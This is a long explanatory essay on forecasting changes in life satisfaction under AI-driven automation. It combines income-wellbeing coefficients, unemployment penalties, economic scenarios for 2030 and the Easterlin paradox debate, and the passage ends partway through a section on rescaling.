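# Forecasting wellbeing under AI-driven automation from evidence on income and unemployment

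## What is being forecast and how wellbeing is measured

Artificial intelligence may make countries much richer and leave many of their people without paid work. Survey organisations have asked people in more than 150 countries how good their lives are, and economists and psychologists have compared the answers of richer and poorer people, and of people with and without jobs. A forecast of wellbeing under automation uses these findings to estimate how much the extra income would raise life satisfaction, how much the loss of work would lower it, and which effect would be larger.

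In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson asks whether the gains from artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks) will make people happier, and how they will find meaning without work. Her answer depends on who receives the gains. If most go to the owners of AI systems and other capital, people who lose their jobs lose their income too. If governments spread the gains widely, the same people could end up with more money than they used to earn. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, Marinescu thinks that public transfers could replace lost wages, more easily if AI makes the economy more productive, but that the happiness and meaning that jobs provide may be harder to replace. Forecasts therefore need to cover both shared and unshared abundance, and ask in each case whether the money makes up for the lost work.

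### Life satisfaction, mood and meaning

"Wellbeing" covers several things that do not always change together. The standard division comes from the OECD, which advises national statistics offices. Its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) separates life evaluation, a person's considered judgement of their life; affect, how they feel at a particular time; and eudaimonia, their sense that they are living well and that what they do has meaning.

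Each has its own survey question. For life evaluation, the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends the life satisfaction question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). For day-to-day mood, interviewers ask how happy, worried, calm or sad people felt yesterday, and for meaning they ask how worthwhile people find the things they do, again from 0 to 10. The Gallup World Poll, a survey in more than 150 countries, measures life evaluation with the Cantril ladder. People picture a ladder whose bottom step, 0, is the worst possible life for them and whose top step, 10, is the best, and say which step they stand on. Since the life satisfaction question and the ladder both call for a judgement of one's whole life from 0 to 10, a forecast can treat a point on one as roughly a point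 on the other.

Unemployed people can be much less satisfied with their lives than employed people and still have the same average mood over a day. In 2008 Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region. Each person rated their life as a whole and recorded how strongly they had felt various good and bad emotions during each activity of the previous day. The employed rated their lives at 7.1 out of 10 and the unemployed at 4.6. Yet average mood over the day, calculated as positive feelings minus negative ones, was 4.23 for the employed and 4.24 for the unemployed. The unemployed felt worse than the employed during most of the same activities, but this was offset because they did not spend six hours a day working, which the employed rated among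 their least pleasant activities. Across individuals, the correlation between life satisfaction and average mood was only 0.32.

British diaries show a similar pattern. Hoang and Knabe, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, report that unemployed people enjoy their days at least as much as employed people but are much less satisfied with their lives. Hoang and Knabe's preferred explanation is that people judge their whole life against what they and others expect of a life, which includes having a job.

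The result of a forecast therefore depends on which measure of wellbeing it uses. If it measures mood, the German and British results would put the harm of unemployment close to zero. If it measures meaning, extra income might count for little, since Stevenson finds no clear link between income and meaning across countries. Life satisfaction is the practical choice because researchers have used it to study both income and unemployment, so gains and losses come out in the same unit. It is also the question the OECD would keep if a survey had room for only one. But for readers who care mainly about how people feel from hour to hour, the harm of unemployment is likely to be smaller than a life satisfaction forecast implies.

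### Why income enters as a logarithm

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, argue for measuring income by percentage changes. A 100-dollar raise means little to a financial executive and a good deal to someone on the minimum wage, but doubling each one's income might affect them about equally. The natural logarithm of income rises by the same amount for equal percentage increases. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 dollars raises it by 0.69, and so does going from 40,000 to 80,000. Going from 80,000 to 100,000 raises it by only 0.22, although it adds the same 20,000 dollars as the first step.

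The income coefficient, β, is the number of points of life satisfaction that go with a one-unit rise in log income. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) puts it at about 0.4 across individuals in the Gallup data. Doubling income raises log income by 0.69, so it goes with a rise of about 0.4 × 0.69, or 0.28 points out of 10.

With log income, the effect of growth on average wellbeing also depends on how the gains are shared. Suppose a society has two people, one with an income of 20,000 and the other with 80,000, and total income doubles. Average log income rises by 0.41 if the richer person gets all of the new 100,000, by 0.69 if both incomes double, and by 0.87 if the two split the new money equally. With β at 0.4, average wellbeing rises by 0.16, 0.28 or 0.35 points respectively. A forecast therefore needs the average of everyone's log income, because the log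 of average income would be the same in all three cases.

Kahneman and Deaton's well-known finding that mood stops improving above about 75,000 dollars a year is often misremembered as a claim about life satisfaction, which kept rising with log income in their data. Even for mood, *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), by Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, traced the flattening to the least happy fifth of people. Oparina and colleagues found that a simple log curve fits the bottom three-quarters of the world's incomes well but predicts lower satisfaction than most richer people report. Only about 1% of their respondents had household incomes above 75,000 dollars, adjusted for prices and household size, so a forecast in which ordinary people become several times richer than today's rich-country households would rest on little data.

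### What each type of study can show

The simplest evidence is a cross-section, which compares different people at one time. It can cover the whole world, but it cannot easily separate causation from correlation. For example, healthier people may earn more and also be more satisfied, so some of the apparent effect of income may be due to health. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing people who are alike in other respects. In the Gallup data, β is 0.57 without adjustment and 0.40 once Oparina and colleagues adjust for country, year, age, sex, unemployment, education, marital status and health. The adjusted figure could still be too high, because unmeasured differences may remain. It could also be too low, because money may improve health, and adjusting for health would then remove part of a real effect.

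A panel follows the same people over several years and compares each person with their own past, which removes the effect of constant factors such as a cheerful temperament or a privileged childhood. In the three big panels for the UK, Australia and Germany, Oparina and colleagues got income coefficients between a quarter and a half of those they got by pooling the same data without following individuals. Some of the gap is probably bias in the cross-section, but some may be a weakness of panels, since people report their incomes with error and the error matters more when comparing one year with the next.

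Even when a study follows the same people over time, other things can change along with their income or job. Someone may lose a job because of an illness that was already making life worse. To reduce this problem, researchers study people who lose jobs in plant closures or mass layoffs, which have little to do with the individual's own conduct. Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, surveyed German jobseekers every month, starting while they still had jobs. They compared 95 people who became unemployed after such an event with 166 who faced the same threat but stayed in work. Life satisfaction fell in the first month of unemployment, while mood and the sense of meaning showed no immediate change. The comparison assumes that wellbeing in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, which nobody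 can test, and those who lost their jobs had already thought it more likely that they would. Lawes and colleagues also adjusted for those expectations, which partly addresses this difference.

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery who receives something, usually cash. Apart from chance, the two groups then differ only in the cash, so trials give the clearest evidence of cause. They have two limits for a forecast about AI. Researchers cannot assign people to lose their jobs, and a trial changes the incomes of some people while everyone around them stays as before, so it cannot show what happens when a whole country grows richer together. The second limit is serious because of the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people and countries are more satisfied at a given time but that long-run growth does not reliably raise a country's average satisfaction.

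### The accounting formula

The pieces fit together in one line:

**Change in average wellbeing = β × change in average log income − δ × change in the share of people unemployed − spillovers**

The income term requires a value for β and a scenario for household incomes, adjusted for prices and household size and including any government transfers. Shared and unshared abundance differ mainly in this term.

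To calculate the unemployment term, a forecaster needs δ, the number of wellbeing points a person loses on becoming unemployed, and the change in the share of all adults who are unemployed. The official unemployment rate is instead a share of the labour force, which leaves out people who are neither working nor looking for work. If 60% of adults are in the labour force, a rise of ten percentage points in the official rate adds six percentage points to the share of all adults. Under heavy automation, many people might stop looking for work and no longer be counted as unemployed, so a forecaster must also decide whether they lose the same number of wellbeing points.

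δ must exclude lost income, because the income term already counts it. If someone loses a job and their household income falls from 40,000 to 20,000, the income term with β at 0.4 records a loss of 0.28 points. Oparina and colleagues found that unemployed people score 0.45 points lower than others with the same income, so the total loss is 0.73. A forecaster who used 0.73 as δ and also entered the fall in income would subtract the 0.28 twice. Using a raw gap between employed and unemployed people as δ risks the same mistake. In the German interviews, the gap in life satisfaction was 2.5 points, but the employed also had more than three times the household income, which at the same β accounts for about half a point. They were also far more likely to have a degree.

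The same care applies to β. Comparing countries, Oparina and colleagues found a coefficient on national income of 0.75, which fell to 0.61 after adjusting for unemployment, health and other population characteristics. Poorer countries in their sample also tend to differ in these characteristics, so a forecaster who used the larger figure would risk attributing to income some of the benefit of having a job.

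Spillovers are the effects on people who keep their jobs and on the families of those who do not. The spillover term is the number of points these people lose, multiplied by their share of the population. It is negative if they gain. Some evidence suggests the term could be large. If only the unemployed suffered, at 0.45 points each, a country with ten more unemployed people per hundred adults would have an average 0.045 points lower. Oparina and colleagues estimate a gap across countries of about 0.47 points, ten times as much. Not all of this difference is spillover, because countries with high unemployment have other troubles too, and the estimate halves when they add measures such as social support and life expectancy.

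### How large a point is

The Gallup figures for 2009 to 2019 give a sense of scale. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average.

| Country income group | Average on the Cantril ladder | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.5 | 2.27 |
| Lower-middle | 5.2 | 2.34 |
| Upper-middle | 5.7 | 2.27 |
| High | 6.7 | 1.94 |

*Source: Oparina and colleagues.*

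One point is the difference between the average upper-middle-income respondent and the average high-income respondent, and about half a standard deviation within the high-income group. Doubling one person's income raises their score by 0.28 points, or about a seventh of a standard deviation. Becoming unemployed with income unchanged lowers it by 0.45 points, or nearly a quarter of a standard deviation.

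National averages vary much less than individual scores. Their standard deviation across countries and years is 1.12, so a change that would be modest for one person is large for a country. If the average in a high-income country fell by 0.3, it would move almost a third of the way to the upper-middle-income average.

The same figures convert results from studies that used other units. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations in a high-income country is about 0.4 points on the 0–10 scale. Lawes and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100, so ten of their points equal one point on the 0–10 scale. Converting or averaging scores assumes that the step from 3 to 4 means as much as the step from 7 to 8. The OECD recommends numbered scales partly because they encourage people to treat the steps as equal. Comparisons over decades also assume that people keep meaning the same thing by a 7. A shift in that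 meaning, called rescaling, would distort the comparisons.

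## Setting the scenarios: income, its distribution and the number out of work

To use the accounting formula, a forecaster has to turn "AI will automate a lot of work" into numbers. Growth determines total income. Labour's share, the part of national income paid to workers, determines how much reaches people who live on wages, and the rest goes to owners of capital. The share of adults without work determines the size of the unemployment term. Speed also matters, because over thirty years older workers can retire and younger ones can train for something else, while the same change in three years means layoffs. A forecaster also has to say whether people leave work by choice, because estimates of δ come from people who wanted a job and did not have one, and may not fit someone who stops working early on a good income.

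### From AI capabilities to incomes and jobs

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how AI could change most of these numbers in the United States by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models, published the paper in September. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to its three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme) or offer them as predictions.

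The model splits workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62.4% of American workers, and AI can do or speed up their tasks. It leaves all other occupations, such as construction and cleaning, untouched. A scenario is then a set of values for 2030:

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
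| How often people use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Value of a job search outside one's own group, compared with inside it | 17% | 17% | 8% | 4% |

All the 2030 values are assumptions, though some are based on data. The modest scenario's 50 new tasks per 100 matches what happened in the US between 1987 and 2017, and its 17% comes from how often unemployed people switched between the two groups in the 2010s. The mid-2026 figure for affected tasks comes from records of how people use Claude at work. Korinek and colleagues chose the figure for use by judgement. They set it below the 18% of firms that reported using AI in late 2025 because those firms use it for only some of their work.

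In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks and people use it 40% of the time, so they use it for 12% of the economy's work. The gain on that work is 0.45 in logs, and labour earns 60% of income, so productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3%. AI also makes investment more profitable, so firms add machines and computing power until the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would have been. Together, the higher productivity and extra capital raise GDP to 8.3% above its path without AI.

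Labour's share falls because the whole wage bill for an automated task passes to whoever owns the AI system, however small the cost saving. In the substantial scenario, AI automates three quarters of the 12% of tasks, and new tasks for people make up for a quarter of that loss. People therefore lose a net 0.75 × 0.75 × 12%, or about 7%, of their tasks, which alone would take labour's share from 60% to 56%. Smaller effects in both directions nearly cancel out, and the full model gives 56.1%.

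Unemployment depends on how quickly pay adjusts and how easily people can change occupation. If cognitive workers' pay fell immediately to the level at which firms still wanted to employ them all, few would lose their jobs. Korinek and colleagues assume instead that pay closes only half of the gap to that level each year, and firms lay people off in the meantime. Other occupations have more openings, but a software engineer needs time to become an electrician, so laid-off workers search for longer.

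In the modest scenario, GDP is 1.6% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, and unemployment is 3.9% instead of 3.8%, a change too small for most people to notice. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows by 5.4% in the final year and unemployment reaches 4.6%. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% a year, labour's share of income falls to 45%, and 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Overall unemployment reaches 11.9%, higher than the peak of just under 10% after the 2008 financial crisis.

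In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than without AI and income from capital is 81% higher, but total labour income is only 0.5% higher. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than without AI, while pay in other occupations is 34% higher because workers there have become scarce. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. They add that no government has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

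Some of these results are sensitive to numbers that nobody can estimate precisely. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted instantly, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay hardly adjusted, it would be slightly higher than without AI, and 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The same technology can therefore affect forecast wellbeing mainly through income or mainly through unemployment. At the β of 0.4 from the Gallup data, a 42% pay cut lowers a worker's wellbeing by 0.22 points, about half the reduction from unemployment before counting any loss of income.

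The supply of capital matters as much. If investors are slow to build, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends 9% below its path without AI instead of 10% above it. Korinek and colleagues also describe a case in which AI replaces many workers but raises productivity only moderately and capital is scarce. GDP in that case is 7.2% higher, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

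The model probably understates the harm to people who lose their jobs. It assumes that workers who change occupation immediately earn the going rate in the new one, but studies of past layoffs find that people typically return to work on 10–20% less. It also leaves out the further jobs lost when unemployed people spend less. And it keeps the labour force fixed, so everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another, though in reality some would give up.

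### What employment data showed by late 2026

The best American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The paper follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, then compares employment across the groups at each age.

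Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no such gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off, and young workers' employment fell in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, not in those where it assists them.

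Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. AI probably caused part of the gap, but 19% is too high to use in a forecast as AI's effect on young people's jobs.

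French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can more easily perform or assist. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But firms are also ending fewer contracts, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

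Canadian evidence for an effect of AI is weaker still. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in jobs that AI is more likely to replace and in other jobs. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI explains the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. However, the Bank of Canada finds a higher risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations since 2019. As in the United States, this is because people in these occupations have more trouble finding work, not because they lose or leave jobs more often.

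A forecaster cannot tell from any of this which scenario to use. The three paths in Korinek and colleagues' model start from the same point in mid-2026 and separate mostly after 2027, so little change in the labour market in 2026 is consistent with all three. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect, partly because few firms have adopted AI on a large scale.

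The data suggest that young people looking for their first job would be hurt first. So far AI seems to act more by keeping people from getting a job than through layoffs. Studies of unemployment, such as the one by Lawes and colleagues in Germany, often follow people who had a job and lost it, and it is not obvious that a 23-year-old who cannot start a career loses as much wellbeing as a 45-year-old whose employer closes. Some young people who cannot find work will also stay in education and never appear in the unemployment figures.

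### How soon AI could do most work

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks. About a quarter thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product, and 58% thought it would be able to by 2030. For running a small online business with no employees, the figures were 19% and 52%. For making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, 39% said by 2030 and 40% said never. The median respondent expected AI to be capable of six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only two fifths of what it could do. With those answers as inputs, the model gives results close to the substantial scenario.

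Some specialists have described much faster progress. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and outperforms the best human experts at almost all cognitive work by the end of that year. Progress is so fast in this scenario because AI improves its own successors. Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out some of that feedback.

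Even if AI improved that fast, jobs would not have to disappear at the same speed. At the ceiling in Korinek and colleagues' model, AI could do all cognitive work by 2030. If people used it for 60% of that work, as in the extreme scenario, they would use AI for 37% of the economy's tasks instead of 30%. That is a larger shock, but most of the uncertainty would then be about how fast firms adopt AI rather than what it can do.

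The other limit is physical work. Marinescu thinks AI is unlikely to automate most jobs in the medium run, because machines cannot do in-person work cheaply enough. She expects many people to move from intellectual to physical jobs, often after long unemployment and on lower pay. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that, in the Banque de France data, jobs that are easier to do from home are also easier to automate, which fits the first part of her argument.

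Korinek and colleagues build the same expectation into their model by leaving robotics out, which is largely why they stop at 2030. The 34% pay rise outside cognitive occupations therefore depends on robots staying expensive. If capable AI also made robots cheap, the jobs expected to absorb laid-off office workers would start to disappear too, and the forecasts of wage gains and 11.9% unemployment would no longer be reliable.

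### When output rises and wages do not

Britain's early industrial revolution shows how long ordinary people can wait to benefit from a new technology. Between 1760 and 1840, Stevenson writes, output per head increased while labour's share of income fell and real wages barely rose. Economic historians call this the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. Many people born as the new machines spread had finished their working lives before pay began to catch up. Life expectancy in England and Wales also improved little until the 1870s, partly because of crowding and pollution in the industrial cities.

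Nobody surveyed life satisfaction at the time, but under the accounting formula the income term for the typical worker should have been close to zero, because that worker's log income hardly changed over those eighty years. A forecast based on output per head would have wrongly shown a steady rise in wellbeing. The extreme scenario has the same pattern in under four years, with output up by a third and total labour income almost unchanged.

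The comparison has limits. Modern governments tax and redistribute far more than Britain did in 1800, and many workers own some capital through their pensions. Standard economic models also imply that wages catch up once the economy has built enough machines. In the extreme scenario, the average wage would be 30% higher than without AI if capital could expand without limit, but that result requires people to keep tasks that machines do not do. A forecast should therefore cover the years of transition as well as the end point, since a worker who is 58 when the pause begins may retire or die before it ends.

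### Four scenarios for the calculation

The three Anthropic scenarios all stop well short of a world without work, so a fourth is needed to address Stevenson and Marinescu's question of how people would fare with plenty of money and no job. In the fourth, three quarters of workers stop working, and governments use transfers to double every household's income compared with a path without AI. If the extreme scenario's final growth rate continued, GDP would reach double its level without AI by about 2033, so the mid-2030s is a fast but possible date for this scenario. It would require cheap robots as well as capable AI. Labour's share of income would be about 15% if pay for the remaining jobs kept pace with output.

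The table gives two versions of the change in average log income, because the change depends on who owns the capital and what governments do, and neither is in the model. In the shared version, every household's income rises in line with GDP. In the wages-only version, households receive nothing from capital, and a person who becomes unemployed loses half of their household income. Most real countries would fall between the two. The shared figure for the extreme scenario is somewhat too high, because a larger stock of machines costs more to replace as it wears out. With the model's depreciation rate of 5% a year, output after replacement costs is about 27% higher instead of 32%, which lowers the change in log income from 0.281 to 0.24.

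To calculate the number of extra adults without work, we again assume that 60% of adults are in the labour force. In the first three scenarios, all the extra adults without work want a job. In the fourth, some might be glad to stop working and others might feel that nobody needs them, so we have to try both possibilities in the calculation.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Work ends, income shared | Basis |
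|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 | Mid-2030s | Assumed |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +100% | Model; last column assumed |
| Yearly growth at that date | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | – | Model |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 15% | Model; last column assumed |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | – | Model |
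| Extra adults without work, per 100 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 43 | Calculated; last column assumed |
| Change in average log income, shared | 0.016 | 0.080 | 0.281 | 0.693 | Sharing assumed |
| Change in average log income, wages only | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.005 | – | Loss on unemployment assumed |
| Do people choose to leave work? | No | No | No | Try both | Assumed |

*Source for the model figures: Korinek and colleagues.*

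## Estimating what a rise in national income is worth

The scenarios raise average log income by 0.005 to 0.693, and the forecast needs a β to convert those gains into points of life satisfaction. The Gallup estimate of 0.4 comes from comparing richer and poorer people at the same time. AI might instead make nearly everyone in a country richer together, and economists have disagreed for fifty years about whether that raises average satisfaction at all.

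The dispute began with Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study survey data on happiness. In 1974 he showed that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones at any given time. But as the country grew richer, average happiness rose from 1946 to the mid-1950s, then fell, and by 1970 was about the same as at the start. In 1995, after adding Japanese data from 1958 to 1987, he concluded that "raising the incomes of all does not increase the happiness of all". *Paradox Lost?* (Easterlin, 2016) extended the American series to 2014. Average happiness was still flat or slightly down after nearly seventy years, while real GDP per head had more than tripled. If β were 0.4 for a whole country, tripling its income would add about 0.44 points.

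### How the trend test works

The trend in life satisfaction in a single country is weak evidence about the effect of growth. If satisfaction stays flat, something else, such as falling trust, may have cancelled a real benefit of growth, and if it rises, it may have risen for other reasons. Researchers therefore now test the Easterlin paradox by comparing countries to see whether satisfaction rose more where GDP per head grew faster.

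To run the test, Easterlin and O'Connor (2025), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, fit a straight line through each country's average satisfaction in every survey year. The slope is the number of points the country gained or lost per year. They then calculate each country's average yearly growth in real GDP per head between its first and last surveys, plot growth against the satisfaction slopes, and fit a line through the countries. If this second line slopes upward, faster growth went with larger gains in satisfaction.

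Easterlin (2016) compared economic growth with trends in life satisfaction in 43 countries, 21 of them developed. Each country had at least three surveys, spanning at least ten years and one full cycle of recession and recovery. An extra percentage point of yearly growth was associated with only 0.00097 extra points of satisfaction per year on a 1–10 scale, or about 0.1 points over a century.

An extra percentage point of growth adds about 0.01 to log income each year, so dividing this slope, 0.00097, by 0.01 gives a β of about 0.1, or 0.11 on a 0–10 scale. But the estimate is very imprecise. Its p-value of 0.76 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is consistent with a country-wide β of zero, the 0.4 in the Gallup data, or twice that.

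The effect is hard to detect because it is small compared with the noise in surveys. With β at 0.4, a country that grows by 3% a year for thirty years should gain only 0.12 points more than one that grows by 2%. Easterlin estimated that asking people about their finances just before asking about their lives lowers their answers to the second question by almost half a point, and that more extreme labels at the ends of the scale, such as "completely satisfied", lower them by 0.2. He adjusted for both, but an undetected change in a questionnaire with a smaller effect could still hide the gain from thirty years of faster growth.

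### Short series and post-communist recoveries

In the short run, satisfaction rises and falls with the economy. American happiness dropped to its lowest recorded level in the recession of 2007–2009 and improved in the recovery. Bartolini and Sarracino found that the link between GDP and happiness weakens over longer periods and is not significant at 15 years or more. In his review *The Easterlin Paradox*, O’Connor (2026) explains the difference between the short and the long run partly by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. A country can go through several recessions and recoveries and end up richer but no more satisfied. Surveys that start at the bottom of a recession and stop at the next peak will show only the gain.

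The collapse of communism produced the most important case of this problem. Slovenia's GDP fell from 1986 to 1992 and then recovered, but its satisfaction data start in 1992, so they cover only the recovery. Easterlin counted 15 such countries. Their income and satisfaction were both growing unusually fast, so they tend to sit above and to the right of the others on the plot and tilt the line upwards. When he added them to his 43 countries, the relationship became significantly positive.

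Whether the paradox holds worldwide depends partly on whether those countries belong in the test. Leaving them out makes sense for a forecast about AI, because a rich country that doubles its income is not recovering from a collapse in which people lost guaranteed jobs, health care and childcare. But their surveys cover 14 years on average, and leaving out countries where income and satisfaction rose together for that long also removes evidence that income matters. O'Connor answers that, among the 13 countries set apart in the more recent version of the test, those that grew faster did not regain satisfaction any faster.

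### What the critics found

The best-known critics of the Easterlin paradox are Justin Wolfers and Betsey Stevenson. In 2008 they argued that income matters about as much between countries as between people in the same country, which is what we would expect if people value what money buys rather than their rank. In a later paper with Daniel Sacks, they used Gallup data to estimate a coefficient across countries, which Oparina and colleagues convert to about 0.85 on the 0–10 scale. The equivalent for individuals is about 0.55. Easterlin replied that nobody disputes such comparisons at a single date, and that the paradox concerns change over time.

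Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers also studied change over time. *Different Versions of the Easterlin Paradox* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2018) reports that satisfaction rose significantly with income in most of the three researchers' data sets, including one for 30 European countries from 1973 to 2009, but not in the Gallup data for 2005–2011 or in a Latin American survey. Easterlin objected that many of their series were too short. In their data from the World Values Survey, which interviews people in many countries every few years, the average series ran for eleven years and about a third for only three to seven. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers also used only each country's first and last surveys. For South Korea, that method gives a gain of 0.042 points a year, while a line through all five surveys gives 0.028.

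Easterlin and O'Connor repeated the trend test with two data sets covering up to 123 countries. Even with their largest estimate, O'Connor writes, an extra percentage point of yearly growth would need about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. That implies a β of 1, more than twice the value for individuals, because a country that grew one percentage point faster for a century would end up 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, which is one unit of log income. At that rate, an AI boom that doubled incomes would add 0.69 points, and the boom might take ten years rather than a century.

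The defence of the Easterlin paradox therefore depends on Easterlin and O'Connor's lower estimates. According to Oparina and colleagues, when Easterlin and O'Connor exclude the post-communist recoveries, the relationship between national income and wellbeing weakens in both data sets and disappears in the World Values Survey.

For a forecast about a rich country, the results for rich countries matter more than the worldwide ones. Oparina and colleagues followed 28 high-income countries from 2009 to 2019 and compared each with its own past. The coefficient on log GDP per head was 1.21. It fell to 0.70 after they adjusted for unemployment, health, education and other population characteristics, and to 0.27 after they also adjusted for five social variables: social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceived corruption. None of these estimates differs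 significantly from zero, but the confidence interval for the last runs from about −0.6 to 1.1, so there are too few data to tell whether there is an effect.

The adjustment that lowers the estimate from 0.70 to 0.27 may remove a false signal or part of the real benefit of growth, and Oparina and colleagues cannot tell which. Adjusting for health among individuals raises the same doubt. A forecaster who uses 0.27 assumes that wealth from AI would leave health care, social ties and public institutions unchanged.

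European surveys go back further, and the answer depends on which countries are included. Kaiser and Vendrik used satisfaction data from 1973 to 2015 on a 1–4 scale, so their coefficients need multiplying by 3.3 to fit a 0–10 scale. After conversion, the long-run coefficient is 0.03, effectively zero, for nine Western and Northern European countries, 0.33 for all 27 countries, and 2.1 for all 27 except Ireland. Irish GDP grew far faster than the rest, but some of that growth was not real. The OECD put Irish growth at 22% in 2015, largely because of how multinational companies did their accounting, so Kaiser and Vendrik used a World Bank figure of 7% instead. AI companies could inflate GDP in the same way in the countries where they book their profits, which is another reason to use household income rather than GDP in the formula.

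Welsch (2024), in *Explaining Happiness Trends in Europe by Welfare Policies and Economic Growth*, reached a more favourable result for growth by adjusting for each country's initial satisfaction. Denmark and Sweden were already near the top in the early 1980s, so they had less room to rise on a scale that stops at 10. With this adjustment, the fastest-growing of ten European countries gained a predicted 0.26 points more than the slowest between 1981–82 and 2017–18. GDP per head rose 2.75-fold in the fastest and 1.89-fold in the slowest, which implies a β of nearly 0.8. With only ten countries, the result is marginally significant. The adjustment may also create part of it, because a country whose first survey came out too low by chance will seem to improve later.

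Plant (2022), in *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*, written for the Happier Lives Institute, judged that Easterlin had the stronger case in the debate. That seems right for the United States and the rich countries of north-western Europe, which grew a great deal without a matching rise in reported satisfaction. For rich countries in general, the data are consistent with anything from no effect to an effect larger than the one among individuals.

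### Three explanations for a flat trend

The most common explanation is comparison with other people. Suppose a person's satisfaction rises by 0.4 points for each unit of their own log income and falls by 0.3 for each unit of other people's. They gain 0.28 points if only their own income doubles, but 0.07 if everyone's does. The correct β is then 0.4 for individuals and 0.1 for the whole country. Easterlin and O’Connor cite Australian evidence that spending on goods other people can see drives the link between income and happiness, which fits this account.

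Comparison between neighbours does not by itself explain why people in rich countries are more satisfied than people in poor ones. Easterlin attributed the difference not to GDP but to policies for stable employment and social protection, which the countries that industrialised first were also the first to adopt. O’Connor calls this the head-start hypothesis. If it is right, the cross-country coefficients of 0.6 to 0.85 are of little use for predicting what further growth would do.

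The second explanation is adaptation. People judge their income against what they used to have, and they get used to having more. Someone whose income rises from 40,000 to 80,000 dollars feels the improvement less once 80,000 seems normal. Easterlin thought people adapt less to changes in family life and health than to changes in income. Lottery winners are a test of whether adaptation or comparison with others better explains the pattern, because they get richer while the people around them don't. Adaptation would make their gain in wellbeing fade, whereas comparison would let it last.

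Under both explanations, people are no more satisfied than before. Under the third, rescaling, they are more satisfied, but they now have to be more satisfied than before to answer 7. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, write the difference as two formulas, where *h* is how satisfied people actually are and *f* is how they convert that into a number from 0 to 10.

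**Comparison or adaptation: reported satisfaction = f( h(income, standard) )**

**Rescaling: reported satisfaction = f( h(income), standard )**

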